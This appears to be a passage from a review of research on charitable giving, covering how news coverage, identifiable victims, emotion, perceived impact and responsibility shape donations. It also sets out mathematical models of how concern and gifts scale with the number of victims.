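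During the Olympics, the networks were about 5 percentage points less likely to cover a disaster, and the government was about 6 points less likely to send relief. A disaster during the Games needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. Busy news days had a similar effect. For disasters that reached the news only when little else was happening, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 points, with a standard error of 25 points. The average effect across all disasters is probably no more than 16 points, because the worst disasters receive relief anyway and many minor ones never do.

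Officials may have been watching the Olympics themselves, or busy with whatever filled the news. Eisensee and Strömberg's result stayed the same when they left out the Games that had caused political disputes. When they left out the busiest third of news periods in each year, the estimates were similar but less precise.

Their figures also separate deaths from survivors in need. A disaster with ten times as many deaths was about 10 percentage points more likely to be covered by the networks and about 10 points more likely to receive official relief. A disaster that affected ten times as many people was also about 10 points more likely to receive relief, but only 3 points more likely to be covered. Most private donors learn about foreign disasters from the news, so coverage that depends more on deaths than on survivors could explain much of what Evangelidis and van den Bergh found in the donation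 records, even if the donors themselves had no preference for disasters with many deaths.

Both probabilities rise slowly with the death toll. An increase from 10 deaths to 100 adds as much as an increase from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second adds a hundred times as many deaths. But Eisensee and Strömberg chose an equation with this shape, so their estimates do not test it.

The type of disaster affects news coverage far more than its size does. A food shortage must kill nearly 39,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that kills one. A disaster in Africa must cause about 45 times as many deaths as a similar one in Europe to have the same chance. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found some of the same preferences in more recent data, covering 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage of disasters followed the number of deaths closely,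 and it favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods and droughts.

### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015, newspapers and websites around the world published photographs of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned as his family tried to reach Greece. By then the war in Syria had killed at least 250,000 people. Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" rose sharply, then fell over the following weeks but stayed above their August level.

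The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees a month earlier, so its records cover the weeks before and after the photograph. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* cites a 55-fold increase in daily donations. The fund took in an average of 34,284 crowns a day in the week before the photograph and 1,908,437 in the week after. The daily average fell to 404,626 crowns in the second week, and by the sixth it was no longer significantly above its level before the photograph. Regular giving lasted longer. The number of people who signed up to give every month rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and very few had cancelled by January.

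Hundreds of thousands of deaths had not produced anything like this response, and some psychologists see that as evidence that one identified child can move people when mass deaths have not. But Alan Kurdi's photograph was also on front pages around the world, and more than 20 million people saw it on social media. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* contrasts his death with the drowning of 700 refugees in May 2016, which brought no comparable response from politicians. It also notes that the later disaster had considerably less media coverage, so we can't tell from this contrast whether people responded to one child or to the publicity. To separate the two, we would need a photograph of many victims that received as much attention, and these records don't include one.

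The case is also famous because donations rose. Newspapers printed other pictures of refugee children in the following year, and these seem to have had little effect. If we judge the effect of such photographs by the most famous one, we will overestimate it.

The case also does not quite fit the definition of the identifiable-victim effect. Donors could not help Alan Kurdi, and their money went to refugees they could not identify, whereas a gift in response to Rokia's letter was supposed to help Rokia.

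Other evidence on the photograph relies on self-reports or on people who chose to speak. In a survey that *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability* cites, 83% of Canadians who privately sponsored refugees said the boy's death had influenced them at least somewhat, but the survey covered only sponsors, some of whom might have volunteered anyway. *When neoliberals become activists* cites a link between tweeting about his death and expressing solidarity with refugees ten weeks later, but people who already cared about refugees were probably more likely to do both.

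### Totals and individual gifts

The money a fund receives depends on how many people hear about the cause, how many of them give and how much each gives. In an experiment everyone reads the appeal, so only the last two can change, whereas all three can change together in donation records. After the photograph of Alan Kurdi, the number of donations to the Swedish fund rose more than a hundredfold while the total rose 55-fold, so the average donation must have fallen by more than 40%. The extra money came from many new gifts, most of them probably small.

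Donations after disasters may work the same way. If a disaster with ten times as many deaths gets ten times as much coverage, ten times as many people may send $20. Total donations would then rise in proportion to deaths, although no individual gives more. A psychologist who tested these donors one at a time would find them insensitive to scope. A charity's total donations therefore don't show how any of its donors would respond to a larger number of deaths.

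## Psychological explanations and how they have been tested

News coverage affects how many donors a fund attracts, so explanations of what one donor does have to come from experiments. Psychologists have proposed that an appeal works by changing what people feel, how clearly they picture the victims, what they think their money will achieve or whether they think helping is their duty. They have also proposed that people hold back their feelings when they expect helping to be costly. Most of these proposals fit the main findings, so a useful test has to look for a result that only one of them predicts.

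### Feeling as the driver of giving

Slovic and his colleagues argue that feeling is central to giving. In their account, an appeal draws attention to a victim and produces a mental image, which arouses a quick, automatic sense that something is good or bad. This feeling moves the person to give. Västfjäll and colleagues describe this kind of thinking as closer to an on-off switch than a scale, so it responds poorly to numbers.

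If this account is right, people should give more when they feel more, and anything that draws attention away from a victim should reduce both feeling and giving. Västfjäll and colleagues cite an experiment by Dickert and Slovic that supports the link between attention and feeling. People felt more sympathy for a child while looking at the child's picture than when judging from memory, and less when pictures of other children appeared alongside it.

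Västfjäll and colleagues tested the link between feelings and gifts in their own comparisons of one hungry child with two. They asked students how good they felt about donating, on a scale from −1 to 5. The average was 3.7 for one child and 3.3 for two when gifts were hypothetical, and 3.5 and 3.0 when they were real. They then ran a mediation analysis, the usual test of a proposed cause in this field. It checks whether people who read different appeals but report similar feelings still give different amounts. If they don't, researchers conclude that the appeal affects gifts through feelings. In both studies, the difference in gifts between one child and two was no longer significant after adjusting for feelings.

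This is weak evidence that feelings cause gifts, because students were randomly assigned an appeal to read, not a feeling. In the study with real money, students rated their feelings after deciding what to give, so the gift may have caused the feeling. Someone who has just put 50 crowns in an envelope has good reason to feel better about donating than someone who put in 10. Something else may also have caused both. For example, if a letter about one child convinces readers that their money will help, that belief could increase both the gift and the good feeling. The mediation test would then come out positive even if the feeling had no effect on the gift. Ratings of distress have the same problem. A student who has decided to help may report more distress because it fits the decision, or because she was more caring to begin with.

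In their next study, Västfjäll and colleagues recorded activity in the muscles used to smile and frown for the eight seconds after each picture appeared, so they didn't have to rely on ratings that students gave afterward. The table shows average muscle activity, in standardized units, alongside the gifts.

| | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling muscles | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
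| Frowning muscles | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Average gift (crowns) | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Correlation between smiling muscles and gift | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Smiling activity fell as the number of children rose, and it statistically accounted for the fall in gifts. Frowning activity did neither. But nearly all the drop in smiling came with the second child, while gifts fell more between two children and eight than between one and two. If gifts closely followed the feeling that smiling reflects, they should have fallen most when the second child was added.

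In *Neural Underpinnings of the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Genevsky, Västfjäll and colleagues (2013) used brain scans to study the role of feeling in donations to orphans. People gave more to orphans shown in photographs than to those shown only as silhouettes. Pleasant excitement, but not unpleasant excitement, statistically accounted for the difference. Photographs increased activity in many brain regions that process faces and emotions, but only activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuitry, predicted larger gifts.

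Brain scans don't rely on what people say about themselves, but the researchers did not manipulate activity in the nucleus accumbens, just as Västfjäll and colleagues did not manipulate smiling. The activity might reflect a response to the child that leads to a gift, or the warm glow that someone already inclined to give expects to feel. Besides identifying the child, a photograph also shows an expression and is more interesting to look at than a silhouette.

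Researchers also disagree about which feeling matters. Kogut and Ritov's student participants reported the most distress over the single identified child, while Genevsky and colleagues found that pleasant but not unpleasant feelings mattered. An explanation is hard to disprove if any feeling that accompanies larger gifts counts as support for it.

A stronger test is to change people's feelings and see whether their gifts change. Sabato and Kogut did this by experimenting with mood, and participants' emotional reactions to the victims followed the same pattern as their donations. This is better evidence that emotion affects the preference for identifiable victims. But the preference appeared only in a bad mood, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that pleasant excitement produces it.

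The experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* are a more serious problem for the account, because pictures of a child strengthened people's feelings without increasing the amounts they offered. In one experiment, the researchers also varied whether they asked about feelings or donations first, and the order affected both answers, so measuring a feeling can change the donation it is supposed to explain.

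### Why a group may be harder to picture

A related explanation concerns how people form impressions. Psychologists such as Hamilton and Sherman argue that we expect an individual to be a coherent whole, so we pay attention and build an organized picture of that person. We process a group more superficially because we don't expect its members to form a unit. On this view, a group of eight children arouses less feeling than a single child because the reader never forms a clear impression of the group.

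This explanation predicts that people will give more to a group if it seems like a unit, even when the number of children stays the same. In an experiment by Smith, Faro and Burson that Västfjäll and colleagues cite, six children received far more when the appeal described them as siblings than when it described them as unrelated. Västfjäll and colleagues found a similar result with families of two and eight.

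Participants' ratings of their feelings make the result harder to interpret. Positive feelings about helping eight children rose from 2.6 to 3.3 out of 5 when the children were a family, but negative feelings rose slightly more, from 2.4 to 3.2. Ratings of need rose from 2.9 to 3.8. Participants may therefore have given more because they had a clearer impression of the group, or because they believed a family with eight hungry children was in worse trouble. A better test would make a group more coherent without changing how needy it seems, for example by arranging the same pictures differently.

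Cryder and Loewenstein propose a broader version of this idea in *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity*. They treat the identifiable-victim effect as one example of a general rule that people are more generous when a person or cause is tangible. This would explain why a family in a single photograph might attract as much help as one child, but not why Hart and colleagues found no advantage for one girl over many, with or without a photograph.

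### Holding feelings back

In both of these accounts, a group arouses too little feeling from the start. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, proposed instead that people could feel a great deal for a group but stop themselves. On their account, people who see many victims expect that helping will cost a lot of money or that their emotions will overwhelm them. They therefore hold back their feelings before these become strong, and feel less for eight children than for one.

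People do seem to expect helping a group to cost more than helping one person. In a preliminary study, 61 students read about either one child or eight children in Darfur, a war-torn region of Sudan, and rated how costly it would be to help. The average rating was 3.3 out of 7 for one child and 4.5 for eight. Cameron and Payne also noted that, of the 22 studies they had found showing reduced compassion for groups, 15 asked participants for a donation. If people hold back their feelings to avoid paying, the reduction should disappear when they don't expect to be asked for money.

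They tested this with 120 students, who again read about one child or eight. All the students learned that they would later rate their feelings, and half also learned that they would be asked how much they would donate. Expecting this request changed how the number of children affected compassion (p = 0.03). Students who expected it felt less compassion for the eight children than those who did not (p = 0.01), but expecting it had no significant effect on compassion for the single child.

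However, students who expected a request did not feel significantly less for eight children than for one (p = 0.28). The experiment therefore did not clearly produce the pattern it was meant to explain. Without an expected request, students felt more for eight children than for one. Cameron and Payne treat this difference as significant, but their test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.054, just above the usual threshold.

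Their second experiment tested another prediction, that only people who are good at controlling their emotions will feel less for groups. Sixty students saw one, four or eight children and moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they felt. All of them expected a request for money. They then completed a questionnaire on how hard they found it to manage their emotions. Students who managed their emotions well were less upset when they saw more children (p = 0.001), while the number of children made no significant difference to those who managed them poorly (p = 0.24).

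Skilled regulators' slider ratings for groups stayed low, whereas they should have risen and then fallen if people felt strongly about the group and then calmed themselves. The gap between skilled and poor regulators became significant only after 30 seconds. Cameron and Payne conclude that people prevent the feeling from developing. But there were only about 20 students for each number of children, and people who control their emotions well probably differ from others in many ways.

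In the third experiment, Cameron and Payne tried to change emotional control directly. They told some of 112 students to look at the children in a detached way and others to let themselves feel whatever came. Students told to be detached were less upset about eight children than about one in the second half of the minute (p = 0.03), while the other students showed no significant difference. This experiment comes closest to testing a cause, but the instructions made no significant difference to how upset students were about eight children (p = 0.32) or about one (p = 0.89). It is therefore hard to conclude that holding back emotion reduced compassion for groups.

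All three of Cameron and Payne's experiments measured feelings, so even a clear result would not show whether holding back emotion reduces gifts. When they pooled the results, they found less emotion towards eight victims only under the conditions where their account predicted it. The pooled analysis used the same small experiments, so it adds no independent evidence.

The 2022 article *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* repeated the first experiment online with well over 787 people, the number the researchers calculated they would need for an 80% chance of detecting a small interaction. They found no sign of an interaction (p = 0.913). Compassion was greater for eight children whether or not the researchers had told people to expect a request.

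When the researchers then asked participants whether they had expected a request, 67% of those who had been warned about one said yes, compared with 59% of those who had not. A story about suffering children looks like a charity advertisement, so it probably makes people expect a request even without a warning. Because the two groups differed by only eight percentage points, the experiment could hardly show whether expecting a request matters.

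This weakens the replication but also raises doubts about the original experiment, which used the same materials and did not measure what students expected. If the warning had equally little effect on them, its apparent influence on compassion may have been due to chance. Students in a laboratory may, however, have taken the warning more seriously than people online.

The 2022 article also reports two comparisons that don't depend on the warning. People who said they had expected a request felt more compassion than those who had not, which is the opposite of what the account predicts. Difficulty controlling emotions, which the researchers measured with a short questionnaire, did not change how people responded to the number of children. Neither comparison used random assignment. The researchers, who include Slovic and Västfjäll, acknowledge that their results do not rule out emotion regulation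 altogether. They did not repeat the experiment in which students received instructions about their feelings.

### What the gift seems to achieve

People may also give because they think their money will do some good. If so, an appeal affects how much they give by changing what they expect a gift to achieve. Unlike the explanations based on feeling, this one predicts that people will give less when their help covers a smaller share of the need, even if they feel just as much sympathy.

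Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström asked 36 people to compare four versions of the same appeal, each describing a smaller group in need than the last. People became more willing to help as the group got smaller. Their ratings of how useful the help would be accounted for this change, while their ratings of distress, sympathy and responsibility did not.

The evidence on the size of the group in an appeal is more mixed. In Västfjäll and colleagues' study with hypothetical gifts, students thought a donation was less likely to make a real difference with two children than with one (4.1 against 4.4 out of 5). This difference was statistically stronger than the difference in feelings but did not account for the smaller gifts. In the meta-analysis *Helping one or helping many?*, both perceived impact and the pleasure people expected from helping explained more of the effect of group size than empathic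 concern did. A further analysis suggested that these two judgments affect empathic concern, which then affects helping. If so, sympathy might partly result from believing that help will work. But researchers usually measured all of these in a single session, so this causal order is an assumption of the analysis.

Donors can also feel discouraged when they know their gift will work. *Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015) reports a series of experiments in which people learned about children they could help and others they could not. Bad feelings about the children they could not help reduced the warm glow of helping the others. The researchers call this pseudoinefficacy because the gift does as much good but feels less worthwhile. They regard it as non-rational to be put off helping one child because another cannot be helped.

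Pseudoinefficacy differs from the ordinary belief that a gift is too small to matter. If a woman thinks $10 cannot feed Rokia during a famine, a charity could correct her false belief. With pseudoinefficacy, she knows that $10 will feed Rokia but feels sad about the other children, so better information about what her gift buys will not help. A charity might do better to leave those children out of the appeal. The Real Good Center's *bad vibes negative images reduce charitable giving* quotes the researchers' example of a charity that printed "3 million in need" above a picture of a starving child.

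Separating the two explanations requires asking people both what they think their gift will achieve and how they feel about giving it. If pseudoinefficacy is the right explanation, adding children the donor cannot help should make people feel less good about giving without changing what they think the gift will achieve.

### Responsibility, and three mediators compared

People sometimes help because they think it is their duty, even if they feel little sympathy or could do more good elsewhere. This account predicts that the donor's relationship to the victim will matter more than the victim's face or the size of the group. It could also explain insensitivity to numbers if people feel obliged to give something, but not more when more people need it.

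Most studies test one explanation of one effect, which makes it easy to find support for the explanation a researcher favours. In *Emotional reactions, perceived impact and perceived responsibility mediate the identifiable victim effect*, Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2015) tested several explanations of three effects. In each of the first three studies, participants read four versions of an appeal that differed in one respect. For each version, they rated their distress and sympathy, the impact of helping, their responsibility to help and their motivation to help. Erlandsson (2013) describes the appeals in *Different Mechanisms Underlie the Identified Victim Effect, Proportion Dominance Effect*.

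| Appeal | What changed | People | Rating that accounted for the change in motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor a children's village in Africa | How much participants learned about one child | 58 | Sympathy |
| Pay for a vaccine to cure 275 children of meningitis | Size of the group the children belonged to | 40 | Perceived impact |
| Donate a kidney to a girl | How close the participant was to her father | 40 | Perceived responsibility |

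A fourth study showed each participant only one version of each appeal and included decisions about real money. It largely gave the same results.

These results are good evidence that no single explanation accounts for every pattern in giving. If people always acted on sympathy, it should have explained the vaccine results too. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, also argue that identification and the number of victims affect giving by different routes. They link feelings about the victims and about giving to how vividly people imagine the victims and how much people think they can achieve.

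However, the design makes some of this matching likely, because participants in the first three studies saw all four versions and could tell what the researchers were changing. A participant who notices that only the relationship to the girl's father differs will naturally report a change in their sense of responsibility. Responsibility may have affected the participant's motivation, but the rating might also just describe what they noticed in the appeal. The fourth study reduces this problem but still relies on ratings as mediators.

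Erlandsson also asked people for their reasons. In an experiment from his thesis, *Underlying psychological mechanisms of helping effects* (2015), participants divided five Swedish crowns between two projects and could not split the money equally. Overall, they did not favour the project with an identified victim over the one described by statistics, but those who did favour it gave more emotional reasons than those who chose the statistics. People may invent such reasons after choosing, but the result shows that feelings could matter to some donors even when donors on average prefer neither project.

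### When the effect itself doesn't replicate

If people don't give more to identified victims on average, there is less for a theory of the effect to explain. Finding a mediator in the original studies doesn't make it more likely that the effect is real. Suppose that, by chance, the students who read about one child are kinder than those who read about eight. They will give more and also report more sympathy. A mediation analysis will then find that sympathy accounts for the larger gifts, although the appeal caused neither the extra sympathy nor the extra giving.

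A failed replication can still show which step in the proposed explanation failed. In Majumder and others' large replication with one child or eight, identification did not increase distress over the single child, so added distress could not have raised gifts. In the experiments with pictures of a child, feelings did increase but gifts did not, which suggests that stronger feelings are not enough to make people give more.

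Both results leave open the possibility that feelings sometimes affect donations. An appeal might arouse a much stronger emotion than the ones tested, or people might act on their feelings only when they have cash in hand. These are new claims that need their own tests.

### Flat giving and falling giving

Several explanations could account for giving that stays the same as the number of victims rises. Donors may picture one typical victim, as in judgment by prototype, or get the same warm glow however many people they help. They may also feel a duty to give something, or have a fixed idea of what they can spare. All of these predict about the same gift for one child as for eight, so we can't tell which is right from flat giving alone.

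The large experiments give little reason to think that giving falls as the number of victims rises. If it does fall, something must get worse as the number grows. The group may become harder to picture, people may hold back their feelings, or the gift may seem less effective or less satisfying.

Giving could also stay flat if compassion rises with the number of victims but people's efforts to suppress it rise just as fast. Cameron and Payne's first experiment fits this explanation. Students who did not expect to be asked to donate felt more compassion for eight children than for one, while those who expected to be asked felt about the same for both. But it would be a coincidence if the two influences cancelled out in study after study, and giving could stay flat without that coincidence if people give according to what they can spare.

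In the 2022 replication, seeing eight children worsened people's mood more than seeing one, but they did not give more. This suggests that unresponsive feelings are not the whole explanation either. The imaginary $25 that people had to give from may have limited their gifts.

Even if giving never falls as the group in an appeal gets larger, perceived impact still explains why people value the same help less when it meets a smaller share of the need. The water-purification experiment, which found this pattern, replicated with large effects.

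## Mathematical models of how concern grows with numbers

Most psychological explanations predict only whether giving will rise, stay level or fall as the number of people in need grows. A formula also predicts by how much. Writing the explanations as formulas also shows that some predict the same gifts even though they sound different.

### Four curves

Let V(n) be the value a person places on saving n lives, scaled so that V(1) = 1. If every life counts equally, V(n) = n. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2007) treats this straight line as a normative model, or a model of how people should value lives. He also allows for a second normative model, in which the curve bends upward when deaths are numerous enough to threaten a whole community's survival.

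The curves that describe how people actually value lives come from psychophysics. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that people notice a change in a stimulus only if it exceeds a fixed percentage of its original level. Gustav Fechner proposed that sensation therefore grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1,000 deaths to 1,100 feels like the same step as going from 10 to 11. S. S. Stevens later found that a power curve, V(n) = n^β, fits sensations better, usually with β below 1. In some studies of brightness, β is 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright.

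Slovic's last curve describes the collapse of compassion. Concern rises from zero to its peak at one person, starts to fall at two and collapses at some larger number. In *Scope Insensitivity*, Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015) write this as a power curve with a negative exponent. The table compares the four curves, with exponents of 0.5 and −0.5 as examples.

| Curve | Formula | 1 life | 2 lives | 100 lives | 10,000 lives |
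|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | n | 1 | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Power | n^0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 10 | 100 |
| Logarithmic | ln(1 + n) / ln 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Collapse | n^−0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The power and logarithmic curves are close for small groups and far apart for large ones, so they are hard to distinguish in an experiment with one, two and eight children. The collapse curve makes little sense as a measure of what people want. If saving two lives were worth less to someone than saving one, she would pay to prevent the second rescue. Slovic proposed the curve to describe feeling, and it can also describe donations when each person sees only one appeal.

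Psychophysical numbing doesn't follow from any of these curves if n is the number of lives saved, because saving 4,500 refugees then has the same value in a camp of 11,000 as in a camp of 250,000. To produce numbing, we have to apply the curve to deaths and value a rescue by how much it reduces the loss. With β = 0.5, cutting deaths from 11,000 to 6,500 reduces the loss by about 24 units, while cutting them from 250,000 to 245,500 reduces it by only about 4.5.

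This version fits one set of results well. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked students how many lives a treatment must save to deserve $10 million. Slovic points out in *Valuing life* that the median answers imply $1,111 per life for a disease that kills 15,000 people a year, but $100 per life for one that kills 290,000. With β = 0.25, saving the median number of lives reduces the loss by nearly the same amount for each of the three diseases in the experiment (2.27, 2.22 and 2.33 units). But three medians are a weak test of the curve, because we are free to choose its exponent. The students who demanded the same number of lives for every disease were following a different rule, in which only the number saved counts.

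Dickert and colleagues asked 41 people in Vienna to imagine distributing up to €5,000 in a village where an unknown number of the 100 inhabitants were short of food. When shown graphs of possible rules, most chose the straight line, in which the money rises in proportion to the number in need, and nobody chose the collapse curve. But when the same people chose between two food projects, most preferred saving 102 people out of 115 to saving 105 out of 247. This departs only slightly from the straight line, since it saves three fewer people.

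### The exponent behind the bird survey

For a power curve, the exponent is the logarithm of the ratio of payments divided by the logarithm of the ratio of quantities. For the survey on birds and oil ponds, this gives

β = ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095 / 4.605 ≈ 0.02

With β at 0.02, doubling the number of birds raises the offer by only about 1.4%, whereas it would double the offer if β were 1.

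This calculation uses only the two ends of the range. The group that read about 20,000 birds offered $78, so the exponent is about −0.01 over the first tenfold increase and 0.05 over the second. The survey also can't show which curve is right, because a power curve through the two end points predicts $83.90 for 20,000 birds and a logarithmic curve through the same points predicts $84.

The other surveys Kahneman and colleagues collected imply larger exponents, of about 0.06 for wilderness areas and just over 0.2 for road injuries and the risk from drinking water. Researchers have found similar values for reactions to deaths. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* compared each country's daily deaths with a score for how Twitter users perceived them. The statistically significant exponents ranged from 0.085 to 0.36, although the model fit Spain's data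 poorly. The article cites laboratory experiments on death statistics that gave an exponent of 0.32.

These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Tweeting is free, but a person who offers to pay has to consider what else she could do with the money, so her offers may rise more slowly than her concern.

### Ranking a death toll against remembered ones

Fechner's and Stevens's curves describe falling sensitivity but don't explain why it falls. In 2009, Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed an explanation based on a theory called decision by sampling. *Searching Choices* (Moat, Olivola and colleagues, 2016) summarizes their work. On this account, people who hear about a disaster compare its death toll with those of other deadly events they remember, rather than relying on a fixed value for, say, 100 deaths. Their shock equals the proportion of remembered tolls that are no larger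 than the new one.

Suppose a man remembers ten events, which killed 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 30, 90, 400 and 3,000 people. A disaster with 10 deaths is at least as bad as five of the ten events, so its shock value is 0.5. If the toll rises to 20, the shock value rises to 0.6. A disaster with 1,000 deaths has a shock value of 0.9, and another 10 deaths would not change it, because he remembers no event with a toll between 1,000 and 1,010.

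The curve flattens because small tolls are much more common than large ones. Olivola and Sagara collected the death tolls of natural and industrial disasters, counted news articles with headlines such as "10 people died" for different numbers, and asked participants to recall deadly events and estimate how many people had died. In all three sets of data, the frequency of a toll fell roughly as a power of its size. Large disasters received more news coverage than their frequency alone would suggest, but small tolls still appeared more often.

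If the share of remembered events with more than n deaths is n^−k, the shock value of n deaths is V(n) = 1 − n^−k. With k = 0.5, this is 0.68 for 10 deaths, 0.90 for 100 and 0.97 for 1,000. The shock value can never exceed 1, whereas the linear, power and logarithmic curves have no upper limit. The theory produces a logarithmic curve, at least up to the largest toll a person remembers, if that person remembers equally many events in each tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 deaths and 100 to 1,000.

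Unlike a fixed curve, decision by sampling predicts that people's reactions depend on the death tolls they have seen. When Olivola and Sagara changed the set of tolls that participants considered, participants judged them differently. People who often hear of disasters with thousands of deaths should also remember more large tolls and so distinguish better between them. Olivola and Sagara tested this by comparing countries. Olivola reports in the British Academy Review (2010) that sensitivity declined more sharply as death tolls rose among respondents in Japan and the United States, which have fewer large disasters, than among respondents in India and Indonesia.

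Choices between risks can reveal this decline. For example, people might choose between a policy under which 100 people will certainly die and one with an even chance of 200 deaths or none. The gamble looks better if 200 deaths seem much less than twice as bad as 100. People in the countries with more large disasters were less inclined to gamble, as the theory predicts. But four countries are too few to rule out other explanations, since they also differ in wealth, religion and trust in government. The experiment that changed the death tolls is better evidence that memory shapes these judgments.

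The theory is about shock at deaths, so it predicts gifts only if they also depend on deaths. This is plausible for disasters, where Evangelidis and van den Bergh found that donations follow the number of deaths and not the number of survivors in need. Dickert and colleagues compare two disasters of 2010. The earthquake in Haiti affected about 3 million people and drew more than $3 billion in aid, while the flood in Pakistan affected about 20 million and drew $2.2 billion. No curve that rises with the number of people affected can explain this, but one that rises with the number of deaths might, because the earthquake killed far more people.

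### One altruism weight, many recipients

Economists usually model concern for others with an altruism weight, the number by which a person multiplies someone else's welfare before adding it to her own. With several recipients, the model also has to specify how their benefits combine. Andreoni (2007), in *Giving gifts to groups*, proposed that if each of n people receives x dollars, the giver values the result at n^b·x. If b is 1, she cares about the total they receive, and if b is 0, she cares only about the average.

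Andreoni estimated b by asking 120 people to divide tokens, worth real money, between themselves and one to nine others. Each person made 24 decisions, which varied in the number of recipients and in what a token was worth to the giver and to each recipient. The best single estimate of b was 0.68, with a standard error of 0.088. Giving two people a dollar each was therefore worth as much to the giver as giving one person $1.59. A dollar for a member of a group of nine counted about half as much as a dollar for a lone recipient.

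Participants varied widely around that average. Andreoni fitted a separate function to each of the 109 participants who were not completely selfish. About 25% of them had a b of 0, so they ignored the number of recipients, and 17% had a b of 1. The other 58% were in between.

An exponent of 0.68 is far above those from the surveys, but it describes what people value, not what they give. When a passed token gave 10 cents to one person, participants passed on about 22 of 90 tokens. When it gave 10 cents to each of three people, they passed on about 31. Gifts grew with an exponent of about 0.3, which is much closer to the surveys. Average gifts also rose in the other two pairs of decisions that differed only in the number of recipients. Andreoni's estimated elasticity of substitution, 1.7 in absolute value, also implies that people spend more on others when each dollar benefits more of them.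 These results make it hard to accept the conclusion he draws from his fitted function, that spending falls as the group grows.

A single exponent may not suit large groups either. Kesternich, Kosfeld and colleagues (2013) studied people who decided whether to provide a good at a cost to a group of payers. They provided it less often when the number of payers rose from one to three at the same cost each, but the average rate did not change from three payers to six, or from six to forty. A power curve steep enough to produce the first drop should also produce another between three payers and forty.

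### Three donors with the same income

To predict a gift, a model has to weigh concern for others against what the donor gives up. Suppose a woman has a monthly income m and gives away g. She values what she keeps at ln(m − g), so each further dollar she gives up hurts a little more. Helping one person costs c dollars, so her gift helps g/c people, and she gives each of them an altruism weight a. She chooses g to maximise

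ln(m − g) + a·g/c

One more dollar costs her 1/(m − g) in satisfaction and gains her a/c. She keeps giving until the two are equal, which happens when m − g = c/a. Her gift is therefore

g = m − c/a

or nothing if c/a exceeds her income. With an income of $1,000, a cost of $10 per child and a weight of 1/99, she keeps $990 and gives $10. The number of children in need appears nowhere in the formula, so it has no effect on her gift.

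Her gift does depend on the cost of helping, to an implausible extent. If the cost per child falls to $5, she keeps $495 and gives $505. If her income rises by $100, she gives away the entire increase. This happens because the formula gives every additional child the same value as the first. Few donors behave like this, so the formula is better as a standard for judging results-minded giving than as a description of it.

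Now consider a donor who responds to n, the number of people in the appeal. She maximises

ln(m − g) + αn^β·ln g

The term ln g means that doubling her gift adds the same satisfaction whether she starts from $10 or $20, and αn^β measures how much the appeal moves her. Another dollar now gains her αn^β/g. Setting this equal to 1/(m − g) gives

g = m·αn^β / (1 + αn^β)

With the same income of $1,000 and α = 1/99, she also gives $10 to one person. The table shows how her gift changes with the number of people in the appeal.

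| β | 1 person | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $92 | $503 |
| 0.5 | $10 | $31 | $92 |
| 0.02 | $10 | $10.47 | $10.95 |
| 0 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| −0.3 | $10 | $5 | $2.50 |

Even a donor with β = 1 multiplies her gift by only about 50 when the number rises a hundredfold, because by then she is giving away half her income. Income hardly limits small gifts, though, so an exponent calculated from them is close to β.

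The cost c of helping one person doesn't affect how much this donor gives. Replacing ln g with ln(g/c), where g/c is the number of people her gift helps, only subtracts the constant ln c and leaves her choice of g unchanged. She responds to the number of people the appeal mentions rather than the number her money would reach, while the results-minded donor does the opposite.

The last donor gives for the warm glow. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, introduced warm glow to correct a model in which people care only about the total that a cause receives. That model predicts that government spending replaces private gifts dollar for dollar, which he considered implausible. He assumed instead that people are not indifferent between their own gifts and the same money from someone else. His donors can care about the total as well, which is why he calls their altruism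 impure. A donor moved by warm glow alone maximises ln(m − g) + w·ln g and gives

g = m·w / (1 + w)

With w = 1/99 this is $10 again, however many people are in need and whatever it costs to help them.

### What would tell the donors apart

All three donors can give roughly the same amount whatever the toll. When β is 0, the number-sensitive formula reduces to the warm-glow formula, so no record of such gifts can distinguish someone who enjoys giving from someone who cares about a cause but ignores its size. A rank-based donor would also look insensitive if every appeal described a toll near the top of those she remembers.

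Researchers can still tell some of these donors apart by changing something other than the number of people in need. The table starts from the same $10 gift to one person and uses β = 0.5 for the donor who responds to numbers.

| Change | Cares about results | Responds to numbers | Warm glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal describes 100 people in need instead of 1 | $10 | $92 | $10 |
| Cost of helping one person halves | $505 | $10 | $10 |
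| Income rises from $1,000 to $1,100 | $110 | $11 | $11 |
| Government taxes her $5 and gives it to the same charity | $5 | $9.95 | $9.95 |

Some experiments provide evidence against the model of a donor who cares only about results. When treating eight sick children costs no more than treating one, such a donor should give much more to the group, if she gives at all. But participants in the large replication gave about as much to the group as to the single child.

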